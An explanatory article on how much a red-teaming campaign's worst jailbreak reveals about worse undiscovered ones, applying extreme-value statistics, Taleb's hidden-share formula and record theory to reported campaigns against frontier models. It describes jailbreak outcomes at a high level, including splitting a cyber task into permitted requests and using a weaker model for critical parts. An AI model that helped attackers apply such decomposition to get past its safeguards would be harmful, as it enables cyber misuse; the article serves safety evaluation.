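# Does the worst jailbreak found in red-teaming show how bad the worst jailbreak could be?

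## What a red-teaming campaign reports and what it leaves unseen

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains output they are meant to block, such as working ransomware or help with a chemical weapon. The safeguards include the model's own training to refuse and, in many products, classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan a conversation and stop it when it looks dangerous. In red-teaming, developers test these safeguards by asking people, and increasingly other AI models, to attack them. Every red-teaming effort is finite, and one with a limited number of trials, hours or dollars is called a campaign.

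When the campaign ends, the developer usually reports either the worst thing it found or that it found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. Universal jailbreaks get this attention because serious misuse takes many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, argues that a significant cyberattack needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. By its reasoning, the effort rises exponentially if the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each exchange, while an attacker with a universal jailbreak only has to find one.

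### Both statements, about one model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model released that June with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, describes a public red-teaming campaign. Anthropic and Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, offered the public rewards for breaking the cyber safeguards. By June 5, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defines here as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, but they found two jailbreaks that each worked on a specific task. Both tasks were among the simpler ones in the set and had legitimate as well as harmful uses.

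The worst finding came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In about two more days, they extended it to longer tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps. The jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps, but the testers could not reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI called these results interim and was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

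Whether a result counts as a jailbreak depends partly on the rules used to judge it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Claude Fable 5.1, reports that the contractor Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests. The contractor submitted 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted work and that the other ten had split a task into requests its policy allows. Four of those ten ended in a working exploit, with a weaker second model supplying the critical parts. Under stricter rules, some of these might have counted as jailbreaks, and the worst reported finding would then have been different for the same model.

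A result of "none found" also depends a good deal on how hard the testers looked. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A vulnerability need not be a universal jailbreak, but The Decoder reported that AISI did find a universal jailbreak against the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Success rate, reliability and severity

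People often run together three different measurements of a jailbreak.

The success rate is the share of a campaign's attempts that succeed. In a November 2026 competition on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. A low rate gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of producing at least one success. The multi-turn test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore uses a stricter score, in which a model given a budget of n attempts passes only if it avoids unsafe help on all n.

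Reliability is how often a technique works when someone repeats it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal hundreds of times and usable instructions once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this as the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed query shows the unwanted behaviour. They found many queries with a small but nonzero elicitation probability, often under 1%. A tester who tried such a query once would almost certainly have concluded that it didn't work.

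Severity is how much harm a successful jailbreak makes possible. A technique that works one time in 500 can still be very severe if the one answer describes an unknown flaw in widely used software. Under the draft rating scheme that Anthropic published in 2026, a dangerous enough output can raise a jailbreak's rating even when the technique is narrow or unreliable.

The Fable 5 results combine success rate, severity and reliability. Two successes in 100,000 attempts is a success rate of about 0.002%. Both were on simple tasks, which concerns severity, and AISI's word "sometimes" concerns reliability. The distinction matters because success rates and reliabilities can't exceed 100%, while severity has no ceiling known in advance. One jailbreak could be a thousand times worse than another, so the worst one found is a much weaker guide to the worst one possible.

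### A campaign of 1,000 trials

Suppose a red-teaming campaign runs 1,000 trials, each a single scored attempt. Judges give each trial a severity score proportional to harm, so a score of 50 means twice the harm of a score of 25. Most trials score low. The units are arbitrary, so let the highest score, called the observed maximum, be 100.

The distribution is the proportion of trials that would land at each score if the same testers could go on attacking the same model in the same way forever. Its tail is the far upper end, where trials are rare and the harm per trial is large. A thousand trials describe the middle of the distribution well, because 500 scores lie on either side of the median, but they describe the tail badly. The score that only one trial in a thousand exceeds must be estimated from one or two data points, and there are no data above 100.

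Inferring anything about the next trial from these 1,000 requires an assumption about how they relate. The usual one is that the trials are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and each is equally likely to produce the maximum. The assumption holds when a fixed list of prompts is run in random order against an unchanging model.

Real campaigns break the assumption in several ways:

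- **Attackers learn.** AISI's multi-step jailbreak of Fable 5 came after the single-question version because the testers built it out of the single-question version. When attackers adapt, the worst result is more likely to turn up late.
- **Developers repair.** OpenAI reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again, so later trials face a harder target.
- **Topics differ.** In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. If testers work through one topic and then another, the order of their trials is informative.

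A partial remedy is to count larger units. Messages within one conversation are not exchangeable, but whole conversations might be, and the complete efforts of separate teams are more likely to be. This makes n smaller, because a campaign of 100,000 messages may contain only a few dozen independent efforts.

### Three kinds of tail

If exchangeability holds, the shape of the tail determines how much higher the maximum would have been had the testers run 10,000 trials instead of 1,000. The score that one trial in n exceeds, called the typical maximum below, is a convenient stand-in for the maximum of n trials. According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, the top of a distribution comes to resemble one of three forms under fairly broad conditions. Jones and colleagues also rely on this result.

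If the tail has **an upper limit**, no trial can score above it. More trials bring the observed maximum closer to the limit, in smaller and smaller steps. If the limit is 110, more trials can raise the observed maximum of 100 by at most 10.

**An exponential-type tail.** In the simplest case the probability of exceeding a score x is e^(−x/β), where β sets the scale. Setting this equal to 1/n gives a typical maximum of β·ln n. Ten times as many trials therefore *add* a fixed amount, β·ln 10, or about 2.3β, however many trials came before. (For some members of this family, the normal distribution among them, the added amount slowly shrinks.)

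With a **power-law tail**, the probability of exceeding a score x is C·x^(−α) for large x, where C is a constant and α is the tail exponent. Exceeding twice a given score is four times rarer at α = 2, but only about 2.4 times rarer at α = 1.25. A smaller α means a heavier tail, and at α of 1 or less the mean severity is infinite. Setting C·x^(−α) equal to 1/n gives a typical maximum of (C·n)^(1/α) for n trials, so ten times as many trials *multiply* the typical maximum by 10^(1/α), which is 3.2 at α = 2 and 6.3 at α = 1.25.

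Statisticians describe the three cases with one number, the tail index ξ. It is negative for a tail with an upper limit, zero for an exponential-type tail, and positive for a power law, where it equals 1/α.

For each type of tail, the table starts with a typical maximum score of 100 after 1,000 trials and shows the typical maximum for longer campaigns. The top row assumes that scores cannot exceed 110 and that the gap between the typical maximum and this limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials (ξ = −0.5). The exponential row assumes that the simple formula holds for all scores from zero upwards.

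| Tail | 1,000 trials | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit at 110 | 100 | 107 | 109 | 109.7 |
| Exponential | 100 | 133 | 167 | 200 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 100 | 316 | 1,000 | 3,162 |
| Power law, α = 1.25 | 100 | 631 | 3,981 | 25,119 |

All four rows show the same worst severity at 1,000 trials. If a developer reports only that "the worst severity was 100", readers cannot tell which row applies, and the rows differ by a factor of more than 200 after a million attempts. For scale, Gray Swan's November competition drew 5.7 million attempts.

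The observed maximum is also noisy. With α = 2 and a typical maximum of 100, nine campaigns in ten would report a worst score between about 58 and 440, with the variation due to luck alone. Two equally good teams could test the same model with the same methods and report worst scores that differ by a factor of several.

The severity scale can also make the tail of harm look thinner than it is. If each level stands for a multiple of the harm at the level below, the scores track the logarithm of harm, and the logarithm of a power-law quantity has an exponential tail. A rise in the maximum score from level 3 to level 4 may therefore represent a several-fold rise in damage.

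### Three questions to put to a campaign's result

**How likely is a worse case?** If trial 1,001 is exchangeable with the first 1,000 and no two scores tie, it has a 1 in 1,001 chance of scoring higher than all of them. This is the exceedance probability averaged over all the campaigns that might have happened, and it is the same for every row of the table. This question is the easiest of the three to answer because it requires no knowledge of the tail.

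How much worse a new worst case would be depends mainly on the tail of the score distribution. Trials that beat 100 average about 103 in the row with the upper limit, 114 in the exponential row, 200 for the power law with α = 2, and 500 for α = 1.25. Someone who knows only that a worse case is unlikely therefore can't tell whether it adds a negligible risk or accounts for most of the expected harm.

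**Do later attackers resemble the testers?** The 1,000 trials show what one group of people achieved with one set of tools. Jones and colleagues give two reasons why an evaluation can miss a failure that then occurs in use. Real use involves far more queries, and those queries may come from a different distribution. The table covers only the first reason, and the Fable 5 bounty illustrates the second. Anthropic acknowledges that participants had no programming access to the model, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and that they could not rewind a conversation after a block. The public contest also ran on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with similar but not identical safeguards. Attackers also vary greatly in skill, and only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in Gray Swan's November competition broke anything. If attackers after release are better equipped or more skilled than the developer's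 recruits, their trials come from a different distribution with its own tail, and another 100,000 attempts by the original testers would reveal little about it.

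## Taleb's result on the part of a power law above the sample maximum

The expected harm of an attack depends on the mean severity, which is the average over every trial the testers could have run, including very rare ones. A campaign has no data above the highest severity it observed. If severity follows a power law, part of the mean comes from values above that maximum. In *What You See and What You Don't See* (2020), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who studies risk and rare events at New York University, calculated how large that part is. He was writing about finance and insurance, where small samples lead people to misjudge risks and returns, but the mathematics applies to any quantity with a power-law tail. He revised the paper in November 2026 to correct errors, some of which AI had spotted. Older accounts, including his own book, still use the old formulas.

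### Splitting the mean at the maximum

The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution. No score falls below a minimum L, and the probability that a score exceeds x is (L/x)^α for any x above L, where α is the tail exponent. The density φ(x), which describes how common scores near x are, is then α·L^α·x^(−α−1).

Let K be the observed maximum of n trials. The mean adds up all possible scores, each weighted by how common it is, and Taleb cuts this sum in two at K:

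mean = ∫ₗᴷ x·φ(x) dx + ∫ᴷ^∞ x·φ(x) dx

(The first integral runs from L to K, the second from K upwards without limit.) The first is the visible part of the mean and the second is the hidden part. For a Pareto distribution the hidden part works out as

hidden part = α·L^α·K^(1−α) / (α − 1)

This is finite only if α is above 1. Putting K = L gives the whole mean, α·L/(α − 1), and dividing the hidden part by the whole leaves a very short expression for the fraction of the mean that lies above K:

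hidden fraction = (L/K)^(α−1)

If the worst score found is 100 times the minimum, scores above it contribute 1% of the mean when α = 2 and 32% when α = 1.25.

The hidden fraction is more useful when written in terms of the exceedance probability q, the chance that one new trial exceeds K. For a Pareto distribution, q = (L/K)^α, so the hidden fraction equals q^(1−1/α). *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same relation for wealth. At α = 1.1, the richest 20% of people hold about 86% of the total. (The paper's exponents describe the density, so they are larger by 1 than the ones used here.) In a red-teaming campaign, the trials that would exceed the observed maximum correspond to the richest people. They are perhaps one trial in a thousand, but at α = 1.25 they account for about a quarter of the total severity, since 0.001^0.2 ≈ 0.25.

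### Averaging over campaigns

K is partly luck, so Taleb averages the hidden fraction over all the values K might have taken. This requires the distribution of the maximum, which Sabhapandit (2019), in *Extremes and Records*, derives from a simple observation. The maximum of n independent trials is below x only if every one of them is below x. For Pareto scores, that has probability (1 − (L/x)^α)^n, which for large n is very close to

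exp(−n·(L/x)^α)

This is the Fréchet distribution, the limiting form for the maximum of any power-law quantity. Its scale, L·n^(1/α), is the typical maximum of n trials.

The averaging is easiest with a change of variable. Let T = n·q, the number of trials in a second campaign of the same size that one would expect to beat K. Substituting into the Fréchet formula shows that T exceeds any value t with probability e^(−t), whatever α is. The hidden fraction is (T/n)^(1−1/α), and the average of T^s over this exponential distribution is Γ(1 + s), which is how mathematicians define the gamma function Γ. With s = 1 − 1/α, the average is Taleb's result:

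**hidden share = Γ(2 − 1/α) · n^(1/α − 1)**

The gamma function extends the factorial to numbers between the integers. For α above 1, its argument here lies between 1 and 2, where Γ stays between 0.88 and 1, so the result depends almost entirely on the power of n. The minimum L drops out, so the units of severity don't matter. Taleb also gives an exact form for the pure Pareto case, which differs from this one by less than 0.1% at n = 1,000.

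| Tail exponent α | Hidden share after 1,000 trials | Average severity of a trial that beats the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 9 times the mean |
| 2 | 2.8% | 28 times |
| 1.5 | 8.9% | 89 times |
| 1.25 | 23% | 231 times |
| 1.1 | 51% | 510 times |

The last column divides the hidden share by 1/1,001, the average chance that a new trial beats the maximum.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* estimates how heavy the tails are in other fields. Converted to the exponent used here, its estimates are about 2.0 for citations of scientific papers, 1.3 for the populations of US cities, 1.1 for the fortunes of the richest Americans and 0.8 for the intensity of wars. The paper's author regards some of these fits as unconfirmed, but values between 1 and 2, where the hidden share is large, are not unusual.

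The hidden share is an average, and individual campaigns vary around it. At α = 1.25 and n = 1,000, nine campaigns in ten would leave between 14% and 31% of the mean above their maximum. If two teams test the same model equally hard, the team whose worst finding is milder will have the more reassuring report, but it leaves more of the mean hidden because its maximum, K, is lower.

Taleb's proposition also covers the average of x^p, known as the moment of order p. The hidden share of this moment is Γ(2 − p/α)·n^(p/α − 1) when p is less than α. This matters if a severity scale understates how steeply harm rises. Suppose scores have α = 3 but harm grows with the square of the score. After 1,000 trials, the hidden share is then 8.9% for mean harm, compared with 0.9% for the mean score.

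The revision corrected the condition on p, among other things. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) has the inequality backwards, with p greater than α. For the mean, where p is 1, the result would then apply only when α is below 1, where the mean is infinite. The book's formula for the expected moment above K is also wrong, because it integrates from L to K and so gives the visible part. With α = 2 and a typical maximum after 1,000 trials, someone using that formula would conclude that about 97% of the mean is hidden, when the correct figure is about 3%.

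### Why the frequency does not depend on the tail

The hidden share depends strongly on α, but the average chance of a worse case is the same for every tail.

Finish a campaign of n trials and run one more. By definition, the new trial beats the old maximum with probability q. The value of q differs from campaign to campaign, so over many campaigns the new trial wins with a frequency equal to the average of q. Now look at the same n + 1 trials without regard to their order. If they are exchangeable and no two scores tie, each is equally likely to be the largest, and the last one is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1). Both calculations describe the same event, so

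average exceedance probability = 1/(n + 1)

The derivation doesn't use the shape of the distribution. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, uses the same symmetry to show that the nth entry in a sequence sets a new record with probability 1/n. In the 2020 abstract, Taleb gave the average probability above the sample maximum as 1/n for power laws. The revision gives the exact value, 1/(n + 1), for every continuous distribution.

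A continuous distribution of scores rules out ties, so rounding scores to fixed levels needs separate treatment (*Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series*, 2017). If judges rate severity on a scale of a few levels, many trials may share the top one, and the chance that the next trial is rated strictly worse falls below 1/(n + 1). But if the top level covers harms of very different sizes, the next jailbreak could be much more harmful without getting a higher rating.

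The 1/(n + 1) is also an average over campaigns. Among campaigns of 1,000 trials, one in twenty has an exceedance probability above 0.3%, three times the average, and one in twenty has one below 0.005%. Testers can't tell from the number of trials alone how far their campaign is from the average.

Heavy tails therefore make the unseen cases worse, as the last column of the table shows, but do not change their expected frequency.

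### The Gaussian case

For comparison, Taleb does the same calculation for the Gaussian (normal) distribution. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the hidden part above K is φ(K), the height of the bell curve at K. To average it, Taleb uses the exact distribution of the maximum, because the limiting form approximates it poorly here. His book quotes the statisticians Fisher and Tippett, who warned that the distribution of normal maxima approaches its limit "with extreme slowness".

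For a bell curve with a mean of zero, the part of the mean hidden above the sample maximum is 0.0249 standard deviations after 100 trials and 0.0032 after 1,000. Taleb uses standard deviations because nothing can be expressed as a share of zero. A bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 can be compared directly with a power law. After 1,000 trials, less than 0.2% of the bell curve's mean is hidden, while the hidden share for a power law with α = 1.25 is more than a hundred times larger.

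The chance of a new maximum is 1 in 1,001 for both the bell curve and the power law. But on the bell curve, a new maximum averages only about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, roughly the same as the old one. Someone whose intuitions come from heights or exam marks will therefore treat the highest value in a large sample as close to the worst there is, which works well enough for heights.

### Why the sample mean is right on average and usually too low

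The sample mean is an unbiased estimate of the true mean, meaning that it is right on average over many samples, even if 23% of the true mean lies above the sample maximum. Each trial has the true mean as its expected value, so the average of n trials does too. Taleb's abstract calls the gap between the in-sample mean and the true mean a "bias", which encourages the mistaken conclusion that the average score in a campaign must be 23% too low. A remark in the revised paper corrects this. Still, at α = 1.25 and n = 1,000, the sample mean is below the true mean in about 80% of samples.

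Both facts follow from how much the largest observation adds to the sample mean. With α = 1.25 and L = 1, the true mean is 5. Over many campaigns of 1,000 trials, the observed maximum averages about 1,153, so it adds about 1.15 to the sample mean on average. That is 23% of the true mean, the same as the hidden share. The two match because, by the exchangeability argument, the average contribution of the largest of n trials to the sample mean exactly equals the average hidden part after n − 1 trials.

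But the average maximum is high because of a few enormous ones. The median maximum is only about 337, which adds 0.34 to the sample mean, or 7% of the true value. The sample mean is therefore too low in most campaigns and far too high in a minority, so the errors balance out on average.

The figure of 0.8 has a theoretical explanation. *Point Process-based Monte Carlo estimation* (2014) notes that for a Pareto distribution with α between 1 and 2, the sum of many draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a stable law with the same exponent. This law plays the role that the normal distribution plays for sums of quantities with finite variance. Here its heavy tail is on the upper side only, and such a variable exceeds its mean with probability 1 − 1/α, a result Simon recalls in *The lower tail problem for homogeneous functionals of stable processes*. The sample mean is therefore too low with a limiting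 probability of 1/α, which is 0.8 at α = 1.25 and 0.91 at α = 1.1, and falls toward one half as α approaches 2.

A simulation in Salazar's *How to not get fooled by the “Empirical Distribution”* (2020) shows the same pattern. Salazar drew 100,000 samples of 1,000 values each from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2 and a true mean of 6. The median sample mean was 4.64 and the 75th percentile was 5.42, so at least three quarters of the samples underestimated the true mean. The average of all the sample means was too high, at 7.66, because one sample had a mean of almost 190,000. Without that sample, the average would have been about 5.8. Even 100 million draws were not enough for the average to settle. This fits Taleb's estimate in *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) that a Pareto distribution with α near 1.14 needs over a billion times as much data as a Gaussian for an equally stable mean.

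The average severity in a single campaign is therefore probably an underestimate, but adding the hidden share doesn't correct it. Dividing every campaign's mean by 0.77 would bring many of the estimates closer to the true mean but push the rare high ones still higher, making the corrected figures about 30% too high on average.

### What the formula assumes

Taleb's calculation needs independent draws from one distribution. The proof of 1/(n + 1) needs only exchangeability, which is a weaker condition, but attackers who learn violate both. Krug calculated how the frequency of records changes when the spread of the distribution grows over time. Suppose the spread grows in proportion to the trial number, so that scores are spread ten times as widely at trial 1,000 as at trial 100. To leading order, the chance that the thousandth trial sets a record rises from 0.1% to about 0.3% for a power law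 with α = 2, 0.7% for an exponential tail and 4% for scores spread evenly up to a rising limit. The frequency now depends on the tail, and the thinnest tail gives the most records. With a thin tail, old scores bunch near the old limit, so even a small improvement in the attackers' methods is enough to beat them.

Assuming one distribution also means assuming that the campaign samples from everything it is supposed to describe. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) studies tails that are hidden because earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. A bank, for instance, never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Taleb's hidden share shrinks as n grows, however slowly, but Mansouri's doesn't, and even unlimited data from the same process can leave the tail risk unresolved. Examining selected hidden cases helps. In experiments with loan repayments that Mansouri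 knew but masked, uncovering a well-chosen 16% removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity, compared with 16% for a random choice. If red-teamers never try some class of request, perhaps because the campaign's rules forbid it, they have a hidden tail of this second kind, and n in Taleb's formula has no effect on it.

The result also assumes that **the sample maximum, K, already lies in the power-law region**. Real quantities that follow a power law usually do so only in the upper part of their range, and α describes the hidden part only if K has reached that region. The mean in the denominator also changes for these quantities, because it includes the part of the distribution that isn't Pareto.

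Because most jailbreak attempts fail, the number of attempts can make a campaign look far more informative about the mean than it is. Suppose failures score zero and only the successes follow a Pareto distribution. The failures then add nothing to either the visible or the hidden part of the mean, and the n in the hidden-share formula becomes the number of successes. At the 2.8% success rate of Gray Swan's November competition, 1,000 attempts would yield about 28 successes. The hidden share would then be about 17% at α = 2 and about 47% at α = 1.25, compared with the table's figures of 2.8% and 23% for 1,000 successes.

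A power law may also stop holding at higher values. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the example of forest fires, whose sizes may follow a power law that cuts off sharply at the top. If jailbreak severity has such a cut-off, the formula overstates the hidden part. A cut-off at ten times the observed maximum would remove 56% of the hidden part if α = 1.25, but only 10% if α = 2. The largest hidden shares therefore rely most on extrapolating far beyond any data, and α is itself difficult to estimate.

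The last condition is that **α is above 1**. As α approaches 1 from above, the hidden share approaches 100% for any number of trials. At 1 or below, the true mean is infinite, so a share of it has no meaning. The average score in a campaign would still be finite, because the number of scores is finite, but it would vary enormously between campaigns and tend to grow with the number of trials.

Even when all these conditions hold, the formula gives an average over unseen cases, not an upper limit on any one of them. Taleb calls the belief in such a limit the Lucretius fallacy, after the Roman poet who wrote about people taking the largest river they had seen for the largest there is. He gives the example of the high-water mark of the 1910 flood in Paris, which some later flood will pass, so the practical question is how far above the mark to build. For a Pareto distribution, scores above K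 also follow a Pareto distribution, with the same α and with K as the new minimum. A trial that beats the observed maximum therefore has a nonzero chance of exceeding it by any multiple, however large. The chance of exceeding it more than tenfold is 1% at α = 2 and 5.6% at α = 1.25.

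## How many more trials a 1,000-trial campaign would need

The number of extra trials depends on what the developer wants to claim about the jailbreaks its testers did not find. After the campaign of 1,000 exchangeable trials with a worst severity score of 100, the developer might want to claim that anything worse is rare, that none of the next N attacks will be worse, or that undiscovered jailbreaks contribute only a little to the mean severity. Some of these claims need fewer than 1,000 trials, while others need over 100 trillion more. Except where a source is named, the numbers below are calculated from the stated formulas, not measured in a real campaign.

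### Claiming that worse cases are rare

Start with an event that testers define in advance, such as finding a universal jailbreak, and suppose every trial has the same chance p of producing it. The probability that n independent trials all miss it is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, such a run of misses would be surprising. The largest p at which the run would still happen 5% of the time solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

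p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. For example, a surgeon with no deaths in 100 patients can only rule out, with 95% confidence, a death rate above about 3%.

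For 1,000 trials the limit is 0.3%, or about 1 in 334.

The confidence limit holds even though the testers chose the threshold of 100, their highest score, after seeing the results, which usually invalidates such a limit. Let x be the score that a fraction p of all possible trials would exceed. The highest observed score has an exceedance probability above p only if it is below x, which means that all n trials scored below x. The probability of that is (1 − p)^n, the same expression as before. The revised paper by Taleb gives the full distribution of the exceedance probability, which is Beta(1, n) for every continuous distribution of scores, so the developer can state the limit without knowing anything about the tail.

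Timber engineers rely on the same reasoning. A building code might require that at least 95% of boards survive a certain load. Glick (1978) calculates in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* that if the weakest of 90 randomly chosen boards survives that load, an engineer can conclude with 99% confidence that the whole population meets the requirement.

Lower limits take many more trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same formula to get 2,995 clean trials for a limit of 1 in 1,000, 29,956 for 1 in 10,000 and 299,572 for 1 in 100,000. A limit of 1 in 1 million needs about 3 million clean trials, 3,000 times as many as the original campaign ran.

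Establishing an upper limit on a rate also takes fewer trials than establishing anything else about it. Suppose a developer wants to use a clean result to show that a new safeguard has halved the rate of harmful outputs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. By Kaur's calculation, 4,602 trials without a harmful output would shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. Measuring a small rate precisely takes even more trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error a tenth that size, takes 10 million samples. That is about 33 times as many as it takes to show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000.

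Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as an example of a practical ceiling, and counts an expert's hundred probes, each informed by the last, as a single trial. By that rule, the 4,508 participants in Gray Swan's November competition are a better guide to its size than the 5.7 million messages they sent.

### Claiming that the next attacks will not beat the maximum

A developer about to release a model may care more about a number of attacks than about a rate. Suppose m further trials follow the first n. If all n + m are exchangeable, the highest score falls among the last m with probability

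chance of a new record = m/(n + m)

Wilks derived this differently in the late 1950s, by averaging over the unknown exceedance probability, and also applied it to planning in *Recurrence of Extreme Observations*. Keeping the chance of a new record in the next m trials at 5% requires n = 19m earlier trials, so 1,000 trials cover only the next 52. Covering a million attacks after release would take 19 million trials. The public bounty on Claude Fable 5, with roughly 100,000 attempts, would cover about 5,300 more, even if every attempt were exchangeable with the later ones.

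Showing that future attacks are unlikely to beat the worst jailbreak found is much harder than showing that worse jailbreaks are rare. After 3 million trials, a developer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million attacks would produce a worse jailbreak, but the next million attacks would still have a 25% chance of producing one.

Another 1,000 trials have a 50% chance (1,000/2,000) of exceeding the first campaign's maximum. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance that the worst of m new queries exceeds a fixed threshold as 1 minus the m-th power of the chance that a single query stays below it. Putting the average exceedance probability of 1/1,001 into that formula gives 63%, which is too high because the old maximum varies between campaigns. The expected number of new trials above the old maximum is about one in both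 calculations, but these trials cluster in the campaigns whose maximum happened to be low, and several of them in one campaign still count as only one new record.

The number of further trials needed to set a new record varies widely. Half of all 1,000-trial campaigns would need no more than another 1,000, but one in twenty would need more than 19,000. Wilks showed that the average is infinite, because a few campaigns find an extraordinarily rare case early on. By contrast, beating the second-highest score takes another 1,000 trials on average. A developer that sees nothing worse in the first 1,000 attacks after release shouldn't conclude much from that, since there was an even chance of it.

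Testers can also use records to check whether their trials are exchangeable. If they are, the nth trial sets a record with probability 1/n, so the expected number of records in n trials is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Glick gives 7.49 for 1,000 trials and 14.39 for a million, and notes that people, including mathematicians, usually guess far too high. The standard deviation at 1,000 trials is 2.42, so if the highest score in a red-teaming campaign rose 15 times in 1,000 trials, the attackers were probably learning. British track and field championships likewise produced records much more often than Oxford rainfall did, because training improved.

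Even a small departure from exchangeability can matter more than the number of trials. A theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a book on prediction methods that rely on exchangeability, implies that after n trials, the chance that the next one sets a new maximum is at most 1/(n + 1) plus a penalty. The penalty is roughly the average amount by which swapping the new trial with an earlier one could change the probability of any outcome. If that amount is one percentage point, the guaranteed limit after 1,000 trials rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Running a million trials would shrink the 0.1% to almost nothing but would not reduce the penalty.

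### Claiming that little of the mean severity is hidden

Neither of the claims so far involves the tail exponent α, but a claim about mean severity does. Setting Taleb's hidden share, Γ(2 − 1/α)·n^(1/α − 1), equal to a target s and solving for n gives

n = (Γ(2 − 1/α)/s)^(α/(α − 1))

With α = 2 and a target of 5%, the fraction in brackets is 0.886/0.05 = 17.7 and the power is 2, so n is 314. With α = 1.25, the fraction is similar, at 18.4, but the power is 5, so n is 2.1 million.

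| Claim | Total trials needed | Further trials after the first 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Worse cases are rarer than 1 in 1,000 (95% confidence) | 2,995 | 1,995 |
| Worse cases are rarer than 1 in a million (95% confidence) | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |
| The next 52 trials have at most a 5% chance of a new record | 988 | none |
| The next 1,000 trials have at most a 5% chance of one | 19,000 | 18,000 |
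| The next million trials have at most a 5% chance of one | 19 million | 19 million |
| At most 5% of the mean is hidden, α = 3 | 77 | none |
| The same, α = 2 | 314 | none |
| The same, α = 1.5 | 5,700 | 4,700 |
| The same, α = 1.25 | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| The same, α = 1.1 | 1.2 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^14 |
| The same, α of 1 or less | no number is enough | no number is enough |

At α = 1.1, the campaign would need to be about 20 million times the size of Gray Swan's November competition. When α is 1 or less, no campaign is long enough, because the mean is infinite.

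Meeting a stricter target also takes far more trials when the tail is heavy. Halving the hidden share takes 4 times as many trials at α = 2, 32 times as many at α = 1.25, and 2,048 times as many at α = 1.1.

These rows depend strongly on α, so a modest error in estimating it can leave much more of the mean hidden than a team expects. A team that believes α is 1.5 would stop at 5,700 trials and expect 5% of the mean to be hidden. If α is really 1.25, 16% is still hidden at that point.

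The hidden-share rows also describe an average over campaigns. A developer that wants 95% confidence about its own campaign needs more trials, a number calculated by combining the limit on the exceedance probability with the Pareto formula for the hidden fraction. At α = 2, the requirement rises from 314 trials to about 1,200, so the 1,000-trial campaign falls slightly short. At α = 1.25, it rises from 2.1 million to 9.6 million.

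If failed attempts score zero, the totals in these rows are numbers of successes. At the competition's success rate of 2.8%, getting 77 successes would take about 2,750 attempts, so 1,000 attempts would not be enough even at α = 3. At α = 1.25, the campaign would need about 75 million attempts.

At 77 trials, only 5% of the mean is hidden on average, but the sample mean still varies a good deal from one campaign to another. In his earlier work on sample sizes, Taleb calculated that a Pareto distribution with α = 3 needs 543 observations for its mean to be as stable as the mean of 30 Gaussian observations.

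### Reaching the tail with fewer trials

Some methods reach rare events without millions of direct trials. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks one very small probability into a chain of larger ones. The procedure draws prompts at random from a distribution fixed beforehand, scores the responses, and keeps the most severe fraction, for example a tenth. It then varies the kept prompts to make new ones, keeps only those whose responses are at least as severe as the cut-off, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth, six rounds reach events with a probability of one in a million. The researchers estimated the probability of severe behaviour in 12 models with as few as 200 evaluations.

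The reduction in trials depends on knowing the probability at each step. Ordinary automated red-teaming also steers towards severe failures, but Eshra and colleagues point out that it shifts the distribution of prompts without tracking how likely the failures were under the original distribution. It may find a worse jailbreak sooner, but its number of attempts cannot be used in the rule of three.

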